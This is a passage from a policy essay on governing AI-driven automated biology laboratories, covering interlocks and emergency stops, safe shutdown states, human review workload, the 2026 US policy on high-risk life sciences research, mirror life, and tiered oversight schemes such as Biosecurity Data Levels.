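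Interlocks are the last control before the equipment moves. They are necessary because a language model can write fluent instructions without understanding their physical effects, a problem that *Safe-SDL* (2026) calls the "Syntax-to-Safety Gap". *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* proposes running each program in a simulated copy of the laboratory first. The simulation would reject a program that overfilled a container, shook it too fast, risked a collision or mixed incompatible chemicals.

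A simulation includes only the state that somebody has recorded. *Experiment-as-Code Labs* (2026) notes that the hazard of running a centrifuge depends on what is inside, whether the rotor is sealed and what precautions the facility has, and ordinary device software has no information about any of these. An interlock should therefore check the real equipment immediately before the action.

Cameras can help detect problems during a procedure, but reducing false alarms can mean missing more problems, as BioMARS appears to show. Its first visual check caught 94% of problems (its recall), with a false-positive rate of 8.7%. A second check by a vision-language model cut the false-positive rate to 1.4%, and the robot pauses only after this confirmation. However, the published precision and F1 score, which combines precision with recall, imply that recall after the second check was only about 70%.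 That may be acceptable for a dropped pipette tip, but for a breach of containment, a laboratory should accept the false alarms and pause on the first warning.

*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* argues that the emergency stop must remain independent of the AI system. If the stop signal passes through the agent's software, a fault there could disable the stop along with the agent.

### Halting is not switching off

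Unlike most software, a laboratory may still be dangerous after it stops running. Cells keep growing and use up their nutrients, and the ventilation that keeps an organism inside a room needs power. The stop condition therefore has to specify a safe state for each kind of material.

| What is in progress | What could go wrong if everything loses power | Safe state |
|---|---|---|
| Cell-free reactions | Usually only lost data | Sealed plates stay where they are, and the software blocks new jobs |
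| Cell cultures | The incubator cools and the cultures deteriorate | Closed dishes in a working incubator, with a named person who will feed or destroy them by a set time |
| A centrifuge or heated device | Somebody opens it too early | The device runs down under its own controls and stays shut until it is still and cool |
| An organism that requires containment | Airflow, alarms or door locks fail | Containment stays on, samples are in sealed containers, and only trained staff enter |

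An emergency stop that cuts power to the robot arms should leave the incubators and containment systems running. It should also stop the arms without making them drop what they hold.

Cell cultures can also die during a long review. Those in BioMARS needed fresh nutrients every two to three days, so they would not survive a two-week investigation untended. Somebody must decide beforehand whether staff will keep the cultures alive, freeze them or destroy them. If staff keep them alive, the rules for the halt must allow a few care tasks, and people should do those tasks if the agent's behaviour caused the halt. Destroying the cultures may be safest, but it can also destroy evidence of what went wrong, so the laboratory should keep a secured sample with the records where that is safe.

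When something goes wrong in an unattended laboratory, no one is there to respond. A reasonable condition for unattended runs is that the equipment can hold a safe state by itself for longer than a trained person needs to arrive. An overnight run is fine if sealed cultures are safe for twelve hours and the person on call lives an hour away, but not if an organism needs attention within 20 minutes.

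Most halts will have ordinary causes. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* observes that failures a person would correct without thinking may stop an automated workflow. Staff will therefore practise the shutdown plan fairly often, which is useful, but they may come to assume that every alarm is a minor fault, such as a stuck plate.

### The limits of human approval

Requiring a person to approve every physical action could take a team of full-time reviewers. If an automated laboratory receives 2,000 requests a day and each review takes two minutes, the reviews take about 67 hours a day, which would fill the shifts of about eight reviewers. Covering weekends as well would take nearly 12 people working 40 hours a week.

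The reviewers' attention would be a bigger problem than their salaries. If one request in 10,000 is dangerous, the laboratory gets one every five days, and each of eight reviewers sees one about every 40 days. A reviewer who has approved thousands of harmless requests since the last dangerous one is likely to read the next request quickly. If reviewers also question 1% of harmless requests by mistake, they raise about 100 false alarms for each dangerous request, and their colleagues will press them to question fewer requests.

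In the earlier $100 billion example, an automated check and an alert reviewer together caught 98% of dangerous requests. If fatigue cuts the reviewer's success rate from 90% to 45%, together they catch only 89%. The expected remaining loss then rises to $11 million, which exceeds the step's $10 million benefit even though a person is still in the loop.

The model's speed adds to the pressure on human reviewers. Reshma Shetty of Ginkgo told Scientific American, in *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*, that the model could analyse new data and propose experiments in the time a person needs to get coffee and log in. A reviewer who takes two days will look like the main cause of delay, even if each round of laboratory work takes a day.

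The best approach is for people to approve each round of experiments rather than each mixture. At two minutes each, reviewing all 29,527 mixtures in the GPT-5 project would have taken about 984 hours, and reviewing the 480 plates would have taken 16 hours. There were only six rounds, and one careful review per round of the ingredients, permitted quantities and purpose would probably have caught more problems than a glance at each mixture.

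Approval can similarly cover a class of protocol, with individual review only for requests that depart from it. Suppose 98% of the 2,000 daily requests fit an approved class. Reviewers can then spend ten minutes on each of the remaining 40, five times as long as before, for a total of less than seven hours. A departure might be a new organism, a new material, a larger volume or a changed aim. Software can recognise the first three fairly easily if the records are accurate. A changed aim is harder to detect, so a person should compare each new round of a closed loop with the original purpose.

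One mistaken class approval may cover thousands of runs, so two people should approve each class, and the approval should expire. Reviewers can also check a random sample of routine requests. A 2% sample adds about 39 requests a day, and at two minutes each, the total work still fits within one full-time job.

Auditing a sample of requests is a good way to find repeated errors. If 50 routine requests share the same fault, a 2% sample has about a 64% chance of including at least one. If only one request is faulty, the chance is 2%. Rare but severe dangers therefore need an automatic stop or individual review, because an audit would probably miss them.

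### A complete ban or a narrower one

A complete ban on unattended execution would be easy to understand and fairly easy to check, since anyone can see whether an operator is present. It would also avoid arguments about which organisms are safe. A narrower ban would rely on records, so a mislabelled sample could be run unattended.

A person's presence is a poor measure of oversight. In the ABC-Bench runs, a person acted as the intermediary between the model and the robot but checked only whether the script would compile. A laboratory could comply with a complete ban on unattended runs by paying someone to sit beside the machines all night, even if that person had neither the training nor the authority to stop them.

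A complete ban on unattended runs also stops a great deal of harmless work. Suppose a laboratory does 10,000 unattended runs a year, each worth $1,000 more than the same run with an operator, and 20 of them involve a dangerous organism. A narrower ban that correctly identifies 95% of those 20 runs misses one. The complete ban stops that one too, but costs nearly $10 million more. The complete ban is therefore worthwhile only if leaving that one run unattended adds more than about $10 million of expected harm.

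For some organisms it could easily add that much. A laboratory that works with both harmless and highly dangerous material might therefore ban unattended runs throughout the shared area or, better, move the dangerous work to a separate facility. A laboratory that holds no dangerous organisms and checks what arrives would gain much less from a complete ban. These numbers are invented, and real ones are scarce. GovAI wants a central registry of incidents and near misses that covers AI-enabled work, which would help replace such guesses.

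A ban limited by organism and protocol might look like this:

| Material | Approved protocol | New or changed protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Cell-free mixtures and DNA that has passed screening | May run unattended, with a log | Gate |
| Well-understood harmless strains and cell lines | May run unattended if somebody can arrive in time to make it safe | Gate, with an operator for the first run |
| Unidentified or poorly understood samples | Operator required | Gate and operator |
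| Dangerous pathogens | Hard stop on unattended execution | Hard stop on unattended execution |

Luhachack and colleagues support a distinction of this kind, since they group poorly characterised environmental samples with pathogens and contrast both with low-risk enzyme work. An unknown sample should count as potentially dangerous until somebody has identified it, because otherwise the easiest way to avoid the rule would be to leave a label blank.

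The strongest objection to the last row is that a robot handling a dangerous organism can spare a technician from exposure, so a rule that forces the technician back to the bench could cause the kind of accident it was meant to prevent. The rule should therefore define an operator as a trained person who watches the run and can halt it at any moment. That person may sit outside the containment area if the emergency stop and the cameras work without the agent.

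## Work on extreme-risk pathogens

A laboratory that forbids robots to handle dangerous pathogens unattended has to tell its staff which pathogens the rule covers. Regulators have tried listing pathogens by name, describing the outcomes they want to prevent, and asking whether a pathogen could cause a pandemic. These methods often give different results for the same organism.

### Deciding what counts as extreme

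The Federal Select Agent Program regulates a named list of high-risk pathogens and toxins in the United States. The list has several dozen entries, and anyone who wants to hold a listed pathogen or toxin must register, regardless of who funds the work.

An outcome test classifies work by the experiment being done, so work on a mild virus counts if researchers are trying to make it spread better, but routine diagnostic work on a deadly virus may not. A test of pandemic potential is based on what the pathogen could do in a human population. The US policy of 2024, for example, reserved its strictest review for research that enhanced pathogens likely to spread widely and uncontrollably among people and to cause moderate or severe disease.

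| Agent | On the US list? | Could it cause a pandemic? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthrax bacteria | Yes | Hardly, because they almost never pass from person to person |
| Smallpox virus | Yes | Yes, since most people alive today have no immunity |
| Tuberculosis bacteria | No | Experts usually think not |
| Seasonal influenza virus | No | Not usually in its ordinary form, because most people have some immunity |
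| Mirror bacteria | No, because nobody has made any | Possibly, and in many species at once |

The table has no column for outcomes because the outcome would depend on the experiment. "Extreme risk" in this field usually refers to how fast a new danger could get out of control, which is why the tuberculosis row may look odd for a disease that kills more than a million people a year. Experts seldom expect tuberculosis to cause a dangerous outbreak because it spreads slowly and antibiotics can treat it, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of a report in Science.

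### Older bright lines

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, restricts biological agents and toxins according to their purpose. Nearly 190 countries have promised never to develop, produce or keep them of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification. The ban applies whatever the agent's origin or method of production, so it already covers a weapon designed with AI.

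The wording has remained relevant because it names no organism. But the treaty has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme for years after joining. The wording is also little help to a review committee, since a vaccine laboratory and a weapons laboratory could do the same experiment for different reasons.

The World Health Organization (WHO) declared smallpox eradicated in 1980, and only two laboratories, one in Atlanta and one in Koltsovo, Russia, may keep the smallpox virus. A WHO committee oversees their research. Under WHO's recommendations, no other institution may hold more than 20% of the virus's genome, and nobody may rebuild the virus from DNA. The World Health Assembly has repeatedly postponed destroying the last stocks so that work on vaccines, drugs and tests can continue.

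A percentage of a genome is easy to check, which makes this one of the clearest limits in biology, but people can only follow it if they know what they have. In 2014, staff found forgotten vials of smallpox virus from the 1950s in a storeroom on the NIH campus in Maryland, and two of them still contained live virus.

### What the 2026 policy prohibits

The US policy of July 2026 is the most comprehensive stop condition for pathogen research now in use. In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, NIH director Bhattacharya (2026) calls it the first explicit prohibition on dangerous gain-of-function research. The policy replaces rules built around a limited list of pathogens with an approach based on the potential consequences of research (Cobb, 2026, *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*).

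The United States Government prohibits federal funding for research that meets all of these conditions:

- It involves a biological agent. This covers any microorganism, toxin or infectious material, or any component of one, that can harm people, animals, plants, supplies or natural resources.
- It seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving at least one of seven outcomes.
- It "could result in significant negative societal consequences."

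The seven outcomes alone would cover much useful work. The examples in the right-hand column do not come from the policy.

| Outcome | Useful work that might match the wording |
|---|---|
| Making the agent's effects more harmful | Finding out why one strain causes worse disease than another |
| Disrupting immunity or the effect of a vaccine | Checking whether a vaccine will still work as a virus changes |
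| Making the agent resist treatment or avoid detection | Studying how tuberculosis becomes resistant to an antibiotic |
| Increasing its stability or its ability to spread | Developing a live vaccine that survives without refrigeration |
| Changing which species or tissues it infects | Adapting an influenza virus to grow in eggs for vaccine production |
| Making a host population more susceptible | Breeding mice that can catch a human disease |
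| Creating or rebuilding an eradicated or extinct agent | Rebuilding the 1918 influenza virus to learn why it was so deadly |

The test of societal consequences, which has to separate dangerous projects from the rest, requires a substantially negative effect on an area such as public health, agriculture, the economy, national security or the environment. The policy's examples include a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system and a loss of trade in an important farm commodity. The threshold is therefore well below a pandemic, and a crop disease could reach it.

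This test should clear most examples in the table. Mice that can catch a human disease, for example, will not cause enough illness to fill hospitals. But the word "could" sets no minimum probability, so a nervous reviewer might decide that almost any work on a contagious pathogen meets the test. A lenient reviewer could clear nearly as much work by using the footnote on medical countermeasures, which calls for weighing their benefit against the harm.

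The university group from the earlier example also has to apply these conditions. It aims to make a viral surface protein more stable, and "increasing the stability" of a biological agent is one of the seven listed outcomes. But the protein does not count as an agent, because a component counts only if it can itself cause harm, and this protein cannot infect anyone. The project also would not meet the condition on societal consequences. A scientist who read only the seven outcomes might reasonably have concluded that the project was covered.

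### The class that goes to review

Research needs a review before it can receive federal money if it "could potentially" lead to one of the outcomes and could have serious consequences for society. The lead scientist and a committee at the institution write a full assessment of the risks and benefits and a plan to mitigate the risks. The committee must have at least five qualified members without conflicts of interest. A single independent body, which serves every federal agency, then reviews the project. Its members should include specialists in biosafety, clinical medicine, ethics, cybersecurity and law enforcement.

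This body must confirm that the project is not prohibited, so the mitigation plan must include changes to the experiment that keep it out of the prohibited class, as well as safeguards such as cybersecurity and limits on laboratory access.

The boundary between the two classes is hard to find. Suppose experts think a project has a 10% chance of widening the range of animals that a virus can infect. One reviewer might call this a "substantial risk", which would prohibit the project, while another might say only that the project "could potentially" have this result, which would allow it after review. The policy excludes outcomes that experts consider technically possible but highly unlikely, so the reviewable class seems to have a lower limit. The policy has no similar guidance on how likely an outcome must be for a project to be prohibited rather than reviewed.

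The definition of the mitigation plan makes this worse. It describes the plan as "not a plan on how to allow for the performance of" prohibited or potentially prohibited research, yet the government may fund potentially prohibited research after reviewing that plan. The drafters probably meant that a plan cannot excuse prohibited work, but agencies will have to clarify this in their guidance.

### Halting, audits and penalties

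Before applying for federal money, lead scientists must state in writing whether their project belongs to either class. They must also keep checking once the work starts. The table compares the policy with the nine parts of a stop condition.

| Part | In the 2026 policy |
|---|---|
| Activity | Federally funded life sciences research |
| Trigger | One of the seven outcomes, with possible serious consequences for society |
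| Evidence | The work "may meet" the definition |
| Who may halt | The lead scientist must; nobody else has an explicit duty to |
| Halting | Not described |
| Time | Halt immediately and give notice within 24 hours |
| Who is told | The institution's contact person, its review committee and the funder |
| Exceptions | Faster review in a declared emergency or for work critical to national security |
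| Restart | Not described for prohibited work |

The rule is softer for work that might belong only in the reviewable class. The research "should be halted" while the scientist and the committee assess it, and the policy sets no deadline for telling the funder.

A laboratory should not rely on the federal text alone. The text does not describe a safe state, so a scientist who takes "immediately" too literally could leave live cultures in a worse condition. It also places the duty to halt on the person with the most to lose from halting. An institution's own rules can fix both problems by including a shutdown plan and authorizing a biosafety officer to order a halt.

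The government can penalise violations by withdrawing current funding and barring the scientist or institution from new federal life sciences money for up to five years. Failing to recognise and report an unexpected dangerous result can bring the same penalties. One employee's violation may also count as the employer's. Grant terms must make compliance material to the government's decision to pay, so a violation could lead to claims under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover up to three times its losses from fraud.

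The independent body may audit up to 25% of negative attestations each year to find scientists who wrongly deny that the rules apply. If it received 20,000 and audited a quarter of them, it would read 5,000 a year, or about 20 every working day. If auditors recognised 80% of the wrong ones they read, each wrong attestation would have a 20% chance of being discovered.

That would probably deter most people from lying, given the penalty. But it would leave four in five honest mistakes undiscovered, and scientists who misunderstand an ambiguous definition are likely to make many. The 25% is also a maximum, so the body could audit far fewer, or none, and still comply.

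Agency heads may request expedited review, after consulting two senior White House officials, only when "the potential benefits of the research exceed the potential risks", though one would expect the review itself to establish that. In practice, the officials who want a project done quickly will make the first judgement about whether it is worth the risk.

### What changed from the 2024 policy

The policy it replaced had two categories. Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) explained that one covered studies that could make viruses better able to cause a pandemic, and the other covered a broader range of dual-use research on dangerous pathogens. OSTP, the White House science office, wrote that policy to combine three earlier ones, from 2012, 2014 and 2017.

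| | 2024 policy | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Broader category | Listed agents and toxins, if the research could have certain outcomes | Any biological agent, if the research could potentially have one of seven outcomes and serious consequences |
| Stricter category | Enhanced pathogens that could cause a pandemic | Any biological agent, if the research seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of such an outcome and could have serious consequences |
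| Response in the stricter category | Extra review by the funder's department | No federal funding |
| Final outside review | Within the funding department | One independent body for all agencies |

The largest change is in the third row. The 2024 policy used graded mitigation with a strict top tier. A very risky project could still get funding if reviewers thought its benefits justified the risk and its safeguards were good enough. The 2026 policy turned the top tier into a hard stop and also removed the list that had limited much of the old system to particular agents.

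These changes are in tension because a hard stop is easiest to defend when it covers few cases, and the new definition can apply to any pathogen. A narrower version might have prohibited only enhancing pathogens that could cause a pandemic and left the other outcomes subject to review.

The 2024 policy was due to take effect in May 2025, but that month an executive order directed OSTP to revise or replace it within 120 days. The replacement took more than 14 months. In the meantime, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025), it was unclear whether the older policies still governed the research that the 2024 policy was meant to cover.

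### What agencies had issued by December 2026

NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice released with the policy in July, keeps the agency's existing pauses on projects in place until NIH has issued its own requirements and the independent review body exists.

The policy set deadlines of 90 days for the review body and 120 days for guidance for institutions, and both had passed by the end of November. As of early December 2026, no agency appears to have published its guidance, and the government does not appear to have named the body's members. Another passage of the policy gives agencies 180 days for their guidance, which would move the guidance deadline to January 2027.

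NIH published a draft biosafety policy in August and accepted comments until 19 October. The draft would extend NIH's general laboratory safety rules to all biohazards and cut paperwork for low-risk research. Scientists could not use it to determine whether the July policy prohibits a project.

The delay matters because the policy depends on a review process that does not yet seem to be operating. Until it is, nobody can approve a paused project, even one that might be perfectly acceptable. The reviewable class has in effect become an unintended second hard stop.

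### The line between computer and laboratory

The policy does not prohibit purely computational research, even if it produces designs for new biological agents, unless it involves a country, institution or person on the government's list of concern. The ordinary rules apply once a proposal includes plans to make or modify an agent based on that research. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* reports that OSTP will also convene a group of agencies to monitor developments in AI and biology, but the policy gives this group no power to halt anything.

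This is a sensible place to draw the line for preventing accidents. A computer file cannot infect a technician or escape through a faulty air filter, and many designs would not work if built. Laboratory work is also much easier to oversee, because it requires materials, equipment and a building, while a scientist can run a small design model on a laptop. A ban on computational work on dangerous pathogens would stop much of the work on vaccines and drugs against them. The administration also wants more AI in science, and biotechnology is a priority of its Genesis Mission, launched in November 2025.

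Misuse is a different matter because one person can design an agent and another can build it. A federally funded group could design a dangerous agent and publish the result without ever entering a laboratory. The policy would prohibit that group from making the agent, but someone without federal funding could try. The policy's definition of serious societal consequences includes an "information hazard", so its drafters were aware that information can be harmful, but they left the computational work that might create such a hazard outside the prohibition.

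The exception for entities of concern depends on who is involved, regardless of how dangerous the work is. A harmless protein study loses its funding if it has a listed partner, while a risky design study without one keeps it. This may make sense as a way to keep American money and expertise from rival governments, but it adds little protection against a dangerous design that anyone can download.

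The case for the line therefore depends heavily on the checks between a design and a living organism. The main check is screening DNA orders, which has been largely voluntary in the United States. In June 2026, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and other executives and scientists signed an open letter asking lawmakers to require screening and record-keeping. If Congress requires them, leaving most computation alone will be easier to justify. Another option is to send only models with a capability of concern to a reviewer before development, as Hanke and colleagues propose, and leave other computational work unrestricted.

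Automated laboratories make the line harder to apply. A lead scientist has to classify a project before it starts, but in a closed loop nobody knows in advance which designs the AI system will build. The scientist can therefore attest honestly only for the full range of designs the system is allowed to build. This is easy if the software restricts the system to a few settings of a harmless culture. But if the system is allowed to alter a pathogen in any way, the project should be classified as if it will produce every outcome the system could reach.

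Because the policy also requires scientists to keep evaluating the work, whoever reviews each new round should check it against the original attestation.

### Criticisms and the government's answers

Vague wording worries even people who wanted stricter rules. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist and longtime critic of lax oversight, gave the 2024 policy an A minus, as Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported in The New York Times. He views its successor less favourably. *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (Reardon, 2026) quotes him as saying that agencies could implement it in ways that range "from too permissive to too restrictive."

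The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) calls the distinction between the two classes ambiguous and says that the resulting bans will make the country less able to respond to outbreaks. The United States Government answers that the policy replaces several complex and subjective policies with "a single, clear standard". There is now a single policy, but it may not be clear, because the 10% example suggests that two careful reviewers could still reach opposite decisions.

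Guidance with worked examples could fix much of this, but some uncertainty would remain because researchers cannot always predict an experiment's result, as the immunologist Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University told Science.

Gronvall also believes that the policy is meant "to put a chill on all kinds of research" on infectious disease. It could have that effect whatever its motive. Suppose a university receives $200 million a year in federal life sciences funding. Losing it for five years would cost $1 billion. If a project has a one in 1,000 chance of leading to that penalty, the expected cost is $1 million. That may be more than the university gains from the grant, so a cautious university could turn down a legal project.

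Projects on hold since 2025 suggest that the concern is realistic. 虎嗅网 reports that about half of the 40 projects involve tuberculosis, and that others study antibodies against deadly viruses without using the viruses themselves. NIH identified these projects under the earlier executive order, which used similar wording, so the new review body may well clear many of them.

The government says it does not intend to impede basic or applied research and that the policy does not prohibit developing medical countermeasures. These statements are reassuring about its aims, but a university lawyer will pay more attention to the penalties. A promise not to punish scientists who report a genuinely unexpected result within 24 hours would do more to keep the policy from discouraging legitimate research, and it would make reporting more likely.

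Some critics doubt the country needed another review. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, Allen Segal of ASM said the United States should invest in safer facilities and training rather than risk prohibiting useful research. Brenna Doran, an infection-control consultant, asked in Infection Control Today what specific gap the new committee would fill.

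In a Wall Street Journal article quoted by 虎嗅网, Bhattacharya answers that funding agencies will no longer grade their own homework. This is probably the best argument for the new body. An agency that has chosen and announced a project has reasons to think well of it that outside reviewers don't have. Training and better buildings reduce accidents, but they cannot provide an independent opinion on whether the experiment should happen.

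The third complaint, that the ban does not reach private funding, is mostly true. But an institution that receives any federal life sciences money must check all its research against the definitions and report privately funded work in either class to its main federal funder once a year. A company with no federal money is only "strongly encouraged" to adopt similar oversight, though ignoring this advice may make it harder to get federal grants or contracts later.

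The gap is serious if private laboratories do much of the dangerous work. If they account for 20% of the risk, a funding ban that worked perfectly everywhere else would prevent 80% of the harm, less than the 90% that the earlier $100 billion example requires.

The government acknowledges in a footnote that stopping all such research will require further legislation, and a working group is to explore the options. Congress has considered several bills. GAO, Congress's auditing office, describes a Senate bill from February 2025 that would deny federal research grants to institutions that do certain gain-of-function research. Such a rule could influence privately funded projects at universities, but a company that never applies for grants could ignore it.

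The *Risky Research Review Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) would create a permanent Life Sciences Research Security Board. Because the board would be established by law, a new administration could not abolish it on its own, as it could a White House policy. A House bill (U.S. Congress, 2025) would also let the board add new categories of research by majority vote, which could keep the rules from going out of date. But the bill's definition of federal funding covers grants, contracts and similar awards, so regulating privately funded work would still require a separate law.

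### Mirror life

Mirror life is the clearest case for banning a whole category of work. Many molecules in living things could exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a pair of gloves. Known organisms build their proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. Chemists can make some mirror proteins, but nobody has made a mirror cell.

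In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the Science article *Confronting risks of mirror life* against making mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in natural bacteria. Immune systems recognise many threats by the shape of their molecules, so a mirror bacterium might infect people, animals and plants with little resistance. The viruses that kill natural bacteria would probably be unable to infect it. If it escaped and found enough food, it could spread through many ecosystems, and there might be no way to remove it.

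The group included Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist who had been working towards a mirror cell. They thought that creating one was at least a decade away and asked funders not to support that goal unless compelling evidence showed that mirror life would not be extraordinarily dangerous. The stop they proposed could therefore be lifted if such evidence emerged. They did not want to restrict mirror molecules that cannot reproduce, some of which could become drugs that last longer in the body.

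The break-even test shows why a hard stop looks reasonable here. Suppose a mirror organism would bring $1 billion in benefits, an escape could cost $100 trillion, and containment would prevent 99% of the expected harm. The organism would be worth making only if the chance of that loss without containment were below one in 1,000. Nobody could show by experiment that the chance is that low, because a realistic test would require making the organism. The benefits may also be much smaller than $1 billion, because most of the expected benefits of this field come from mirror molecules rather than mirror organisms.

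The 2026 policy mentions mirror life only in a one-line footnote, which appears twice. The footnote gives "creation of mirror organisms" as an example of the first outcome, making an agent's effects more harmful. The example fits poorly there because a mirror bacterium would be a new organism, not a more harmful version of an existing one. Read strictly, the policy bans such a project only if it also meets the test of societal consequences, though few reviewers would doubt that it does. The policy allows designing a mirror organism on a computer, as it does for other agents.

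Scientists disagree about whether it is time to ban the research. 虎嗅网 reports that some consider a ban premature and that no government has yet prohibited the research by law. The American ban is a condition of funding, so a privately funded laboratory could continue.

Nobody can make a mirror cell today, so banning the final step now takes away no existing product and ends few careers. Agreeing on a ban would be far harder after a company had spent ten years and a billion dollars getting close. The sceptics' case is stronger against a ban that also covers earlier steps, because those steps have other uses and the danger is still only a prediction.

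Ribosomes build proteins in cells. A mirror ribosome, for example, could make mirror proteins for medicine much more easily than chemists can now, but it would also remove one of the main obstacles to making a mirror cell. The US policy does not mention mirror ribosomes. Building one for drug research does not create an organism, but reviewers might decide that the project could lead to a mirror organism and send it to the independent body. They could then require the group to keep the ribosome out of anything that might grow, and to get a new review before combining it with other mirror parts of a cell.

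## Setting tiers for work below the stop

Most biological work with AI falls well below the hard stop, but some of it still needs close supervision. Tiers set in advance how much supervision each kind of work gets. Laboratories have used one such system, biosafety levels, for decades, and it is the obvious model for work with AI.

### Biosafety levels

Biosafety levels (BSL) run from 1 to 4 and set out how a laboratory must contain the organisms it handles.

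| Level | Typical organisms | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| BSL-1 | Microbes that seldom make healthy adults ill, such as laboratory strains of *E. coli* | Open benches, handwashing, basic protective clothing |
| BSL-2 | Causes of moderate disease, such as *Salmonella* | Restricted access, safety cabinets for work that could splash or create airborne droplets |
| BSL-3 | Causes of serious disease that people can catch by breathing, such as tuberculosis bacteria | Air flows into the room, and all open work takes place in cabinets |
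| BSL-4 | Often fatal organisms that are hard to treat, such as Ebola virus | Isolated facility, with air-supplied suits or sealed cabinets |

Risk groups, which NIH currently lists in an appendix to its guidelines, classify organisms, while biosafety levels describe the room, equipment and working practices. An organism's risk group number often matches the biosafety level for working with it, but the procedure can change the level. Staff can usually test a patient's sample for tuberculosis at BSL-2 with extra precautions, but growing the bacteria requires BSL-3 because an accident would expose people to far more of them. In the United States, the scientist usually proposes a level, and the institution's biosafety committee approves or changes it.

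The level also affects which incidents an institution must report. Under the draft policy that NIH (2026) published in August, it would have to report every incident at BSL-3 or BSL-4, including a potential exposure, but only some incidents at lower levels, such as a suspected laboratory infection or a release that could affect the community.

Even BSL-4 only describes how to work with the most dangerous organisms and does not prohibit any work. The rule that only two laboratories may keep smallpox virus comes from the World Health Organization and applies in addition to the biosafety levels.

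Biosafety levels do little to prevent misuse of information. A file of measurements on a dangerous virus cannot infect anyone, so it has no biosafety level, even if an AI model could learn a lot from it. Work with AI therefore needs its own tiers.

### Building a tiered framework

Designers of a tiered scheme first choose what to rate. They usually start with the severity of the possible harm, and most schemes add how easily people can get the tool or how much it does without human involvement. Kato, Ndudzo and colleagues (2026), in *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology*, rate the setting instead of the project. Their four dimensions are the ability to design sequences, access to synthesis, the strength of local oversight, and how clearly the law assigns responsibility when something goes wrong.

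It is better to let severity set the minimum tier, and let the other ratings only raise it, than to average the ratings. Suppose reviewers score severity, access and autonomy from 1 to 4. A dangerous virus that people handle in a locked laboratory scores 4, 1 and 1, for an average of 2. An agent that tunes a harmless enzyme on a widely available platform scores 1, 3 and 3, for an average of about 2.3. Averaging would therefore give the enzyme project stricter safeguards than the virus project.

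Each class of work needs a fixed set of safeguards, and the break-even test can help to choose them. One tier could require safeguards shown to prevent 90% of the harm, which is enough for the earlier $100 billion example. The next could require safeguards shown to prevent 99%, which is enough for a $1 trillion loss. If nobody can show that any set of safeguards is good enough for a class of work, it falls outside the tiers and there is a case for a stop.

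Finally, the framework has to define what moves a project from one tier to another. A new organism, a surprising result or a connection to a new tool should move it up. Switching to a weakened strain or disconnecting the tool could move it down. Any member of the project should be able to move it up quickly, but moving it down should require evidence and an outside reviewer, because project members nearly always want the lower tier.

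### Four current schemes

*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes Biosecurity Data Levels, which classify data that could train an AI model. Hanke and colleagues propose reviewing certain biological AI models before anyone builds them, and Chan and colleagues rank the capabilities of AI systems in a table. In 2025, the National Academies recommended an if-then approach, in which an observed development triggers an evaluation and a response. Luhachack and colleagues have worked out examples of this approach, and *Risk Thresholds and Policy Responses for AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Berke, Haydon and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report from December, extends it.

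| Scheme | Inputs | Classes | Who decides | Strictest result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity Data Levels | What a model could learn from the data | Five levels | The scientist, then a committee, with an independent board for harder cases | Screened users work in a closed system |
| Pre-development review | Expected capabilities, training data, planned openness, benefits | None fixed | The institution, company or funder | Advice not to build the model, as a last resort |
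| Capability table | Capability, accessibility, possible consequences | Four, from Low to High | Developers, DNA companies, laboratories and others, each for their own part | Authorisation and screening |
| If-then approach | Observed developments in data, models and laboratories | None fixed | Government bodies, in the National Academies' version | In Luhachack and colleagues' examples, human approval and restricted access to weights |

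Apart from the last-resort advice against building a model, the strictest results in the table are all ways of doing the work more carefully.

### Biosecurity Data Levels

The levels depend on evidence that models gain much of their ability to work with viruses from viral data. Bloomfield and colleagues point out that the protein model ESM3 and Evo 2 both did worse on virus-related tasks when trained without such data. The levels are named after biosafety levels, but the numbers do not correspond, so BDL-3 data need not come from a BSL-3 laboratory.

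| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not covered below | None required |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and fungi | Managed access, logs, limits on how much each user can download |
| BDL-2 | Traits such as host range and environmental stability, in virus families that could cause animal pandemics | Verified identity, physical security keys, hidden markers that help to trace leaks |
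| BDL-3 | Traits such as transmissibility and resistance to treatment, in families likely to infect people | Approval of the proposed use, work inside a trusted research environment |
| BDL-4 | What makes variants spread better, cause worse disease or evade immunity better than known natural viruses, in families that could cause human pandemics | Screening before access, a trusted research environment, the closest monitoring |

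The vast majority of biological data would stay at BDL-0 with no restrictions. The scheme covers only newly created data, since controlling data that are already public would achieve little.

Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to create a Pathogen Data Board. The lead scientist would classify a dataset before collecting it, using a simple tool from the board. A local or regional committee would check the classification by a guaranteed deadline, and the board would review the more worrying experiments. Scientists could appeal to an independent body. Congress would apply these rules to everyone, whether or not they have federal funding.

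The guaranteed deadline and the appeal are meant to avoid the problems seen with human genetic data, where NIH committees can take months to decide on access and researchers have found some decisions arbitrary. Small laboratories would also need help, because secure environments with enough computing power to train AI models are expensive. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest that Congress pay to build a shared platform, which fees could then support.

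Bloomfield and colleagues criticise older policies for relying on what scientists "reasonably anticipated", yet they use the same phrase in their own definitions of the levels. They intend the board to replace that phrase with objective rules that name virus families, types of data and quantities. Until it does, two committees could easily put the same dataset at different levels.

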